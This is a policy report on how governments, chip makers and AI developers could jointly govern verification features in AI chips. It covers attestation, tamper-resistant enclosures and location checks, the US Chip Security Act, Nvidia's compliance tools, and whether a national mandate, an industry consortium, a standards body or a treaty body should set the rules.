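# How governments, chip makers and AI developers could jointly govern verification features in AI chips

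## Verification features in AI chips and the parties who must agree on them

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or around a computer chip that reports, proves or restricts how the chip's owner uses it. This report concerns the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. Unlike data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, these chips are physical objects that very few firms can make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia for chip design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML among others for manufacturing equipment. A verification feature is a hardware-enabled mechanism that lets an outsider check a claim about a chip, such as its location or its workload. Such a feature is of little use between rivals until both sides accept its design, the tests it must pass and who holds its keys. Governments, chip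 makers and AI developers would need a way to decide these things jointly.

Suppose a company has trained a model in its own data centre and wants to show a rival government that the training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the limit the two countries have agreed on. Handing over the training logs would settle the question but also reveal the company's methods. A neutral inspector could read the logs and report only whether the training stayed under the limit, if the major powers could find an inspector they all trusted. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that they could, and propose building the trusted third party into the hardware. Their paper is the first part of a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder.

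### Proving a fact without showing the work

The proposal starts with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor beside the AI chip that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which pass partial results to one another. Each guarantee processor would count the operations behind a partial result and attach a signed receipt, and the next would add its own count. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations, their receipts combine into a single receipt for X + Y + Z. The last step replaces that sum with a statement that the total is below the ceiling. The rival government receives this statement without learning anything about the model, the data or the exact total. The system has to avoid counting the same work twice. It also has to detect when a developer does part of the computation elsewhere and brings in the result disguised as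 training data, a problem that Petrie and colleagues think is solvable but leave open.

Attestation lets others check what a chip reports about itself. The chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or activity with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. An owner who could load new firmware could make a genuine chip sign false statements about its activity, so the chip also signs a measurement of the code it is running, which the verifier compares with a list of approved versions.

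All of this fails if the owner can open the device and read out the key. A secure enclosure is meant to prevent this, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two grades. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone broke in. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion, for example through a break in a fine conductive mesh, and wipes the keys or permanently disables the chip. IBM and a firm called Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices with the highest US government rating for this kind of protection, and Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the current models. It is unclear whether these devices would withstand an attack by a state, and AI chips give off far more heat than their enclosures have had to handle.

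Perfect protection may be unnecessary. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that a state with a semiconductor laboratory could defeat the defences of a single chip but could not economically do the same to thousands. On that view, the enclosure should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and should leave evidence of an attack by a state. A backdoor inserted at the factory is the worse danger because it would reach every chip in a production run.

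Even a flawless receipt covers only the chips that issue receipts. The company could still have trained a second, larger model on the same machines in the evenings. To rule that out, the company would have to account for the data centre's whole capacity, including idle hours, and show that the declared work uses it up. The rival government would also want to know that no other data centre exists, which chip features cannot show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats chip features as one of six layers of verification, alongside external sensors, network taps, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

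A chip's location is simpler to verify. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so if the exchange takes time *t*, the chip is within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and using several landmarks narrows the area further. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. However, a thief who extracted the chip's key could answer from a machine beside the landmark, so location checks also depend on the enclosure to protect the key.

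The results are coarse, with Petrie and colleagues expecting country-level precision in most cases. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a best case of about 20 miles from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) gives a more cautious assessment, describing the cost of a working system as feasible but "non-trivial" and the shortcomings as significant. It proposes having a certified third party run the servers and send inspectors to follow up the leads.

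### Reporting, proving, refusing

Some verification features only report readings such as temperature, power draw or a count of operations. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain such counters, but they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them the weakest basis for checking a hostile owner. Other features also sign the readings with a protected key, so an outsider no longer has to take the owner's word for them. A third kind goes further and blocks computation without a current licence, outside a permitted region, or past a ceiling on training.

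A chip that refuses forbidden work needs stronger protection against tampering than one that only helps its owner prove compliance. An owner who breaks a tamper-evident seal can no longer prove compliance, and the other side can act on that. But an owner who broke into a chip designed to refuse forbidden work would have an unrestricted chip, unless the enclosure disabled it first.

Two kinds of agreement follow from this. In a verification-based agreement, chips prove compliance and the parties themselves respond to a breach. In a ruleset-based agreement, chips block computations that the agreed rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie (2025) set out the case for each in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the ARIA study. A ruleset-based agreement binds its members more tightly because no state can rewrite the rules alone. A state that wants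 to leave must first make new chips without the restrictions, which gives the others time to react. This kind of agreement could also require less inspection, because the chips cannot break the rules.

But many rules are hard to express in code. A chip running a search for software vulnerabilities cannot detect whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. Worse, a state might secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix it, leaving everyone else bound. Aarne and Petrie judge that an agreement based on verification is likely to be more stable than one enforced by the chips, because a state that detects cheating can drop its own restraint at once. The two approaches could also be combined, with chips blocking a few kinds of training outright and developers sharing verified test results for the rest.

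Under a verification-based agreement, the institution has to decide what counts as proof, while governments remain responsible for retaliation. If the agreement is ruleset-based, the institution writes rules that machines carry out, and whoever signs the rule updates has power over other people's computers.

### What ships today

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by function and readiness. Some appear twice because they have an easy version and a hard version.

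| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative providers; power monitoring; trade-data analysis | Physical inspection | Cloud providers denying access; export controls; licensing through company reports |
| Near-term | Classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; location by timed signals; chip registry | Attestation on commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
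| Needs research and development | Operation counting on the chip | Workload attestation; proof of training; guarantee-processor claims; attestation that withstands states | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Networking limits inside the chip |

The mechanisms in the top row need no new chip features. The data centre in the example would rely on those in the third row, and Ansari finds the same mismatch across the field, where the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Baker and colleagues likewise expect a determined state to get round both the on-chip and the off-chip technology until research advances considerably.

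Commercial products have advanced since April, though. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips, became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). Software on the host machine streams readings to Nvidia. Nvidia also offers attestation on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper chips. The chip signs measurements of its firmware, and an Nvidia service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips, but it has set no start date. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records are used in audits by the US Commerce Department.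 The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for one frontier developer's training hardware.

This attestation works, but it is far from what the rival government in the example needs. A pass shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but not what the chip computed. Nvidia also anchors the keys, supplies the reference values and runs the service that compares them, so a government that distrusts Nvidia, or Washington's influence over it, learns little from the result.

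### Who controls what

Chip designers have the most direct control over verification features. They lay out the chip and sign its firmware, and a chip with secure boot runs only firmware they have signed. Petrie and Aarne conclude that any feature inside the chip needs substantial help from its designer. Designers want to sell chips and keep their designs secret, which gives them reasons both for and against adding these features. New features cost money and may put buyers off. O'Gara and colleagues still see commercial reasons to adopt them, because a government that can check on exported chips has less reason to ban the exports, and a designer could catch customers who link gaming chips together for AI training in breach of its terms.

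Nvidia appears to have been more confident about chip tracking in private than its trade association was in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act, a US bill, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, the bill's co-sponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff privately said they could meet the requirements (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but the November announcement is consistent with his account.

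A reluctant chip designer might not be able to block verification features entirely. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which carries a server's traffic to other servers. Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia systems. Such a card would provide less information about the chip's interior and would be easier to detach.

Foundries turn the design into chips, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make the relevant generations. Any count of all AI chips would have to begin at these plants, as would any search for backdoors added during manufacturing. A foundry could obstruct both by keeping inspectors out. Presumably, it wants to keep its production lines full and must protect the designs of many customers, some of whom compete with each other.

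Server assemblers mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. Their importance depends on the size of the secure enclosure, which could surround one chip, a board, a tray or an entire rack. The larger the enclosure, the more of the security work falls to the assembler. Assemblers would presumably want parts that fit standard racks, don't interfere with cooling and permit repairs. They could delay a scheme by refusing to build around the enclosure, and careless assemblers could let chips go missing before anyone attaches the guarantee processor.

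Cloud companies run the data centres, so they already know who rents which chips, for how long and at what power, and they can cut a customer off. A regulator in the same country might rely on what they report, but a rival government has no reason to. Cloud companies want high utilisation and customers who feel safe, and they could block verification by refusing to install the monitoring software or admit inspectors. If only some countries require verification, customers can also move to countries that don't.

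AI developers hold the models, data and code that other parties want to know about, and want to keep this information secret. Verification technology can help them do so, because the encryption that supports private proof also protects models from theft. A developer can block a verification scheme by declining to produce the proof. It always keeps that option in a verification-based agreement, but using it makes the developer look guilty.

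Governments control export licences, import permission, inspection rights and the orders for their own data centres. Each would like to verify what its rivals do while revealing little about itself. States that buy chips from abroad also worry that chips able to refuse work on command give leverage to whoever issues the command, and Ansari expects these states to resist such a feature. A government can keep a foreign design out of its market or, given time and money, build chips without the feature. China is already investing heavily in its own chip industry.

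### Why no single party can settle it

If one of these parties designed a verification feature alone, the others would distrust it, and rivals would doubt the design even if the designer published it. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Physical defences are harder to check than encryption because the science behind them is less settled.

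Competition is also an obstacle, because a firm that adds the feature alone bears the cost while its competitors sell without it. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would tolerate a price increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent with high-level political backing. A government could remove the disadvantage by making one firm's feature compulsory for all. But commercial security features are often so entangled with the maker's other proprietary parts that competitors could not copy them without the rest, so a common specification would have to come from another source.

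Users, meanwhile, worry that verification will expose their secrets. A device can prove a claim without revealing those secrets only when it can compute the answer, as with a count of operations. Nobody can yet define "this model is safe" precisely enough for that. For such claims, Petrie and colleagues instead propose letting the verifier's representative study the detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. Few developers would accept that from a competitor's government without firm rules on who enters the room and what happens to the findings.

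Aarne and Petrie concluded in 2025 that "some form of international body or forum" would eventually have to govern verification features in AI chips. They say it should standardise a design that its members trust, oversee production and a registry of plants, chips and data centres, and decide which chips are powerful enough to fall under the rules. They expect it to begin with an interim standard, assembled quickly from existing technology, and later replace that with one its members have examined together.

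## Choosing between a national mandate, an industry consortium and a treaty body

Someone would have to found that body. A single state could pass a law covering the chips within its reach, or chip and AI firms could form a consortium. Engineers could open a working group inside a standards body, an organisation whose members agree on technical specifications under published procedures. Governments could also create a new organisation by treaty. The US Congress is close to passing a mandate, so we can examine the text of that bill. For the other routes, we rely on precedents from computing, the internet and nuclear power, and the times in the table are rough guesses based on them.

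| Route | Legal force | Likely time to a first specification | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state's mandate | Binds firms within reach of that state's law | One to two years | Foreign governments and buyers |
| Consortium of firms | Contracts and market pressure | Months if a member donates a design, otherwise a few years | Governments and smaller firms |
| Working group in a standards body | Voluntary until a government writes the standard into law | About three years, longer if members disagree | Anyone who cannot afford to send engineers for years |
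| New intergovernmental body | Binds the states that ratify | Three or four years to found the body, then the technical work | States that stay outside, and firms unless the treaty gives them seats |

### One state's mandate

A country where the chip designers are based can impose a mandate without its rivals' consent and enforce it with penalties it already has. The United States is the obvious candidate, because Nvidia is American and US export law already governs where its best chips may go. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the sponsors' case in the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). He argued that if the country is to export advanced chips at all, it needs confidence that they do not end up with the Chinese military.

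The Chip Security Act began as a more ambitious idea. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and confirm that they stayed where their export licences allowed, and rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, then introduced the Act in May 2025. It called for "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling or exploitation, and gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips.

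The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, with the 180-day deadline extended to one year. The blogger Laiba Rehman suspects that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The committee's version required exported chips to carry a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

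Three months later, Huizenga offered the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, without that phrase. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) applies the duty only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report to Congress by the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the public, companies in the supply chain, academics, and experts in fields from firmware to privacy, and must take their feedback into account. But only the Secretary's own recommendations limit the requirement, so a Secretary who recommended nothing stronger than site audits could satisfy the law by requiring those.

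The Chip Security Act is not yet law, though Bloomberg expects Congress to pass it within days. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December. That text has more than 4,000 pages and includes three chip measures, and the House could vote on it within the week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Act is one of the three, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). The terms discussed below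 are from the June amendment, which the negotiators may have changed.

### What the Act would require

The amendment defines chip security mechanisms broadly. Periodic audits or stock counts at the customer's site qualify. Alternatively, a company with its headquarters in the United States, or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable, can periodically state that it can account for all its chips. The amendment calls these statements attestations, although no chip signs them. A US company that takes this option must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Timed signals to a landmark server also qualify, as does any other method that the Secretary believes can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

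Only the timed signals are clearly a hardware-enabled mechanism. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so two buyers of the same chip could face different checks. That flexibility makes sense for catching smugglers, who favour some countries over others, but it would be a poor basis for a common standard because it would not produce a single design.

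The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. It excludes foundries unless they also design the chips, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. The bill therefore no longer includes Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foreign buyers may still not find this very reassuring, because the amendment does not forbid a kill switch and the department keeps all its other powers under export law.

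The report to Congress is due 210 days after the Act becomes law, draft rules after 270 days, and the final rule and first requirement after a year. After two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary reviews whether to ask for stronger mechanisms. These could take up to two more years to become compulsory. If the president signs the bill before the end of 2026, the first requirement would take effect by the end of 2027, but an upgrade from the first review might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. Nvidia releases a new generation of data-centre chips about every year, so by then the first requirement would be several chip generations old.

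### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association's public objection, "potentially infeasible", conflicts with Foster's account of what Nvidia told him in private. MIT Technology Review published that account on 12 November, and the fullest summary is Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). According to Foster, when he raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster had not asked why Nvidia was not already tracking its chips if it could.

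The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia's newer chips already have the protected keys that a location check needs, but a smaller member of the association may not have them. A company's engineers may also think a feature is easy to build while its lawyers object to being responsible for it on every chip sold abroad. Still, the association's objection is hard to defend against the bill the committee approved that same month, because a firm could have complied through audits alone. At most, the objection applies to the timed signals. The magazine called those the hardest option to circumvent and reported that CSET's September study found them the most cost-effective.

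Nvidia's public position then changed quickly. In October, MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence, the company's monitoring service, could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia avoided the question and replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion" of its products. On 30 November, Nvidia presented its plan to make the tool compulsory under a heading about technology "to Combat Smuggling and Diversion". The tool had existed since 2025, which suggests that the change was driven by politics rather than new engineering.

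The people who know most about whether a verification feature will work are employed by companies that may prefer not to build it, so a government that relies on their public statements will get a cautious answer. Whoever sets up the system, whether through a national mandate, an industry consortium or a treaty body, would need its own engineers to build and test a prototype.

### How a mandate fails abroad

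China's reaction to the Act put sales of an existing chip at risk long before the Act came near a vote. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, which it sold in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia could already track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and that they referred to US lawmakers' call for tracking features.

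A Chinese official reading the amendment would find little to change that view. It names American companies as suitable to vouch for the chips and does not require the Secretary to consult any foreign government. The closest it comes to addressing other countries' concerns is an instruction to clarify how the rules can work where national law restricts the movement of data. When Mast announced the committee's approval, he said the measure was "about winning the AI Arms Race".

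A more basic problem is that the Act exempts chips inside the United States. It requires the US government to be told where exported chips are, but provides no information about American data centres. That is reasonable in an export control, but in an agreement between rivals each side would want to check the other. Turning the mandate into such an agreement would mean extending it to the companies with the most computing power, whose cooperation the exemption helps to secure.

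The drafters considered that buyers might turn to chips without the feature. The Secretary must compare foreign chips with American ones every year. The Secretary may waive the requirements if they put American firms at an undue disadvantage and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have failed to deal with a large enough supply of uncovered foreign chips. The Secretary would give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. If Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough, the mandate could lapse.

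Even so, a mandate could produce records, infrastructure and experience useful to whoever ended up in charge. The amendment lets the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip exported, with its location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. An international body would need a similar record. Landmark servers and a few years' experience with false alarms would also help.

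### A consortium of firms

Nvidia's compulsory tool for checking where its chips are is the simplest form of the industry route, in which one dominant firm imposes a rule on its customers by contract. It needs no vote or treaty, and it applies in countries where US officials cannot easily inspect anything. But Nvidia introduced it under pressure. Stanciuc notes that the company announced it the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to face Congress, and relays Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia also said in the announcement that Congress and the administration should decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and in what quantities.

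A consortium would spread that role over several companies, and chip makers have experience running them. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published the design of Caliptra, a block of circuitry inside a data-centre chip that signs measurements of the chip's firmware. The same year, a group of chip and cloud companies launched UCIe, a standard for connecting small pieces of silicon within one package. Intel donated the specification, so it was ready at launch, and within months Nvidia and the Chinese company Alibaba had seats on the group's board. Firms from rival countries can evidently write a chip specification together when they all want the product.

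Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a broader case for leaving such work to private organisations in *Networks and States* (2010). He argues that governments, each confined to its own territory, are poorly suited to governing a network that crosses their borders, and that institutions built by the network's participants can govern it better. The main test is ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. It has kept a single naming system working across countries that disagree on much else. The argument has some force for chips, because they also cross borders and their makers understand them better than ministries do.

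Mueller concedes that ICANN is too weakly accountable to the people its decisions affect. He also objected to the US government's special authority over it, which came from a Commerce Department contract that ran from ICANN's early years until October 2016. Other governments complained about that authority throughout.

Those weaknesses would be more serious for verification features than they were for domain names. Anyone who leaves the common naming system loses contact with everyone else, so members mostly police themselves. But the owner of an AI chip can disable a location check without any technical loss, and may gain a good deal by doing so. A private body would therefore need a way to punish evasion, and the punishments available to a chip maker, such as withholding updates or refusing further sales, are powers that foreign buyers already fear. A consortium in which Nvidia had the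 largest market share and the most engineers would also struggle to persuade the Chinese government that it was independent of the US government.

Competition law also complicates an industry consortium. Regulators usually approve when rival companies agree on a technical interface, but the companies may be breaking the law if they agree on what customers may do with the product or which customers to refuse. They would want a government's written permission for such agreements. The most likely failure, however, is that members would settle on the feature that costs them least, call it a standard, and use it as a reason for governments not to ask for more.

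### A working group in an existing standards body

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology that already includes American and Chinese experts. A working group there would start with published procedures, a membership and a reputation that a consortium would need years to build. Trade law would also give it some help, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, with exceptions that include national security. A government could therefore make the group's standard compulsory at home and defend that choice abroad, without any parliament having to ratify a treaty.

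The closest precedent is the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that holds keys and records what software a computer has loaded. Its specification is maintained by the Trusted Computing Group, a consortium that AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded in 2003. ISO and the IEC adopted the specification as an international standard in 2009. Software makers came to rely on the module, and most business computers now have one. China, however, developed its own module with Chinese encryption. The international standard was not enough to make Beijing trust a security chip that American companies had designed, and a guarantee processor would require far more trust.

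ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. That assumes members want a result. A company or government that wants no standard can send engineers to raise objections, and each objection takes a meeting or two to resolve. Export controls also slow the work. After the United States restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019, some American companies stopped taking part in standards meetings that Huawei attended because they were unsure what they could legally say. The Commerce Department issued a rule in 2020 to let them return. A working group on the protection of AI chips would discuss much more sensitive designs and would need explicit permission from the start.

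The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is another possible host for a discussion of hardware-enabled governance. Nearly every government belongs to it, and companies can join its technical work. It would give a voice to the many states that buy AI chips but will never make them. ISO's committees do this less well because they depend on whoever sends experts. Like ISO's standards, the ITU's recommendations are voluntary until a government adopts them. But governments lead the ITU, and American and European companies tend to resist when it takes up matters they regard as theirs. In 2019 and 2020, Huawei and other Chinese participants proposed work there on a new set of internet protocols. Western governments and engineers opposed the proposal, partly because they thought the work belonged in the industry-led groups that maintain the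 existing protocols. Chip companies would probably oppose an ITU specification for their products too.

An ISO working group could define what a chip has to report and how another party checks the signature. Even if the standard were good, most of the work would fall to some other organisation, because ISO does not certify products, hold keys or inspect data centres. A failed standard would also look successful for a while, because it would have been published even though two countries read it differently and no chip maker implemented it.

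### A new body founded by treaty

Only a treaty would put the United States and China under the same obligations, including for chips on their own soil. It would also be more likely to survive a change of government than a rule the Secretary of Commerce can waive. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957.

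The International Atomic Energy Agency has to keep the few technically powerful states involved without giving them control of the organisation, and chip governance would face the same problem. All member states sit in the agency's General Conference, which meets yearly and approves the budget. A 35-member Board of Governors takes most of the important decisions. The outgoing Board designates 13 members, chiefly states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. A Director General runs the staff, including the inspectors. For chips, the designated seats might go to the states that host the main designers, foundries and equipment makers, while states that buy chips elect the majority.

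When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report a breach, its Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Board cannot force a state to comply, and any permanent member of the Council can veto action. The IAEA thus works like the institution under a verification-based agreement.

The comparison with the IAEA is weakest in the most important case, checks between the United States and China. IAEA inspections mainly cover states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they choose to offer. A chip agreement modelled on this would inspect smaller countries and largely exempt the United States and China, even though each wants to check on the other. The arms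 treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide for these two countries. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American one. The two governments arranged this without a large international organisation.

Chips also differ from uranium in ways that affect inspection. The IAEA can weigh and measure nuclear material, and a missing quantity is itself evidence. Even a complete count of AI chips would not show what they had computed. IAEA inspectors also bring their own seals and cameras, whereas a guarantee processor would come inside a commercial product, made by a firm that might be a national champion of one of the parties. The treaty would have to bind governments, which would then have to pass laws binding their firms, and a delay at either step would leave chips uncovered.

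Treaties are also hard to amend. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved a larger Board of 43, but the change needs acceptance by two-thirds of them, and a quarter of a century later it had still not taken effect. A chip treaty would therefore have to leave every technical detail to documents that the body can revise itself. The IAEA started quickly, but the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries came into force only in 1970. A treaty body for chips might also exist for years before anyone had to open a data centre to its inspectors.

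Negotiations could begin in the G20, a forum of large economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. The plan includes independent checks, and verification features could be one way to carry them out. The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are all G20 members, but Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not. Because the G20 has no permanent staff and its declarations are not binding, the most it could realistically do in a year is ask experts to prepare a specification or a draft mandate for a later body.

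### Starting with a few states

A founder could begin with one country or a small group and plan for more, without settling on one option permanently. Foster seems to have had something like this in mind from the start. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk from the month the Act appeared, Foster (2025) connected circuitry that proves a chip's location with time-limited licences and international cooperation on licensing the chips. According to Bot Mutiny, his next bill, planned for 2027, would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would revive the part of his plan that the Act dropped, but it would be a second American step, and foreign governments will like it less than the first.

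Nuclear exports offer a more encouraging precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union despite the Cold War, began meeting to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, and each government applies the shared guidelines through its own export law, without a treaty. The supply of AI chips is similarly concentrated, and the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could agree on a common verification feature without waiting for other countries. However, the Soviet Union was a supplier with its own reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China would be the target of a chip suppliers' group unless the members invited it early, and it would have good reason to see the group as export controls imposed by more countries.

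When the state that starts a system keeps control of it, other governments can come to resent that, as happened with ICANN. The US government helped set up ICANN in 1998 and said it would step back within about two years. It took eighteen, and by then the American role had become a lasting grievance for governments that had no complaint about how domain names worked. An American chip registry would contain far more sensitive information than a list of domain names, so the US would be more tempted to keep control of it.

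Whether a national mandate can become a joint system therefore depends on choices the Commerce Department would make in its first year of rule-writing. If it published the specification for its location checks, allied governments could test the design and run their own landmark servers. If it accepted only American companies' statements and kept the server code secret, those governments would have to start again or rely on Washington's assurances. The June amendment permits either course. It also calls for the Secretary to recommend where export controls could loosen for countries that receive chips with the mechanisms, which would give early partners a reason to join. However, it has no provision for sharing the register, the servers or the decisions with those partners after they join.

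## Membership: who takes part, on what terms and who is excluded

The American bill gives allied governments no say over location checks. A joint body could give them one, but how much membership was worth would depend on who else belonged and who could vote. The founders would first have to decide whether governments and companies should sit together.

ISO's members are countries. Each sends one national standards organisation with one vote, and companies take part through their country's delegation. In the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the specification of the Trusted Platform Module, companies vote, while government agencies can join free of charge but without a vote. RISC-V International maintains a free instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands. Its *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026) treat companies and government agencies alike, and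 any organisation can buy a seat on the board. The board includes directors from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Brazil's science ministry.

Brazil risks little by belonging to the same body as Nvidia when that body manages an instruction set, because an instruction set gives nobody power over other people's computers. A body for verification features, however, would decide which chips to cover and what a state must prove, and governments might also have to approve rule updates. Governments are unlikely to let foreign companies outvote them on these decisions.

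The International Labour Organization is one model for including governments and companies in the same body. Each country sends two government delegates, one delegate for employers and one for workers, and all four vote independently. In a chip body with similar rules, a delegate from Nvidia could vote against the US government. But a government that controls its country's chip companies would in effect control their delegates' votes as well as its own.

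Two chambers would probably work better than one. Governments would decide what the chips' features must verify, and engineers from companies, universities and public agencies would write the specification. The division would sometimes be awkward, because some questions, such as how accurate a location check must be, are both political and technical. But each government would have only one vote on the political questions, however many chip companies were based in its country.

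### Seats that members buy, win or inherit

Most hardware consortia sell influence in tiers. The Trusted Computing Group's current terms are typical:

| Tier | Annual fee | Vote | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Adopter (under 100 employees) | $2,500 | None | Comments on specifications |
| Adopter | $7,500 | None | Comments on specifications |
| Associate | $10,000 | In "solution" work groups only | Joins and can chair those groups |
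| Contributor | $15,000 | In all work groups | Joins and can chair any group, sees specifications in progress, can nominate an adviser to the board |
| Liaison (governments, universities, standards bodies) | Free | None | Takes part in work groups |

An Adopter can pay an extra $7,500 to become a Contributor and shape a specification while it is still easy to change. That is a trivial sum for a chip maker. The fee covers any number of a member's employees, so a company that sends forty engineers pays the same as one that sends a single part-time employee.

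When the Trusted Computing Group launched in 2003, most members of the alliance it replaced learned of the change from a mass email that morning. They had to decide whether to join the new group for $7,500 to $50,000 a year (Fisher, in *Trusted Computing Group Forms*). Customers had no formal role until the group created the Associate tier for organisations that use its technology (Dark Reading, *Trusted Computing Group Opens Security Efforts to Enterprise Users*).

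Other consortia give their members less equal power. GlobalPlatform, a consortium for secure chips, offers "heavily weighted voting privileges" for $37,000 a year, according to its *Membership Levels* (2025). The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Corporate Bylaws* (2021) give non-profits and lower-tier companies no vote on adopting a specification. Founders can also reserve board seats for themselves. Under the *Bylaws of Serial ATA International Organization* (SATA-IO), a consortium for a disk-drive connection standard, Intel, Dell, PMC-Sierra and Seagate each appoint a director for as long as they remain members. The other members compete for five seats.

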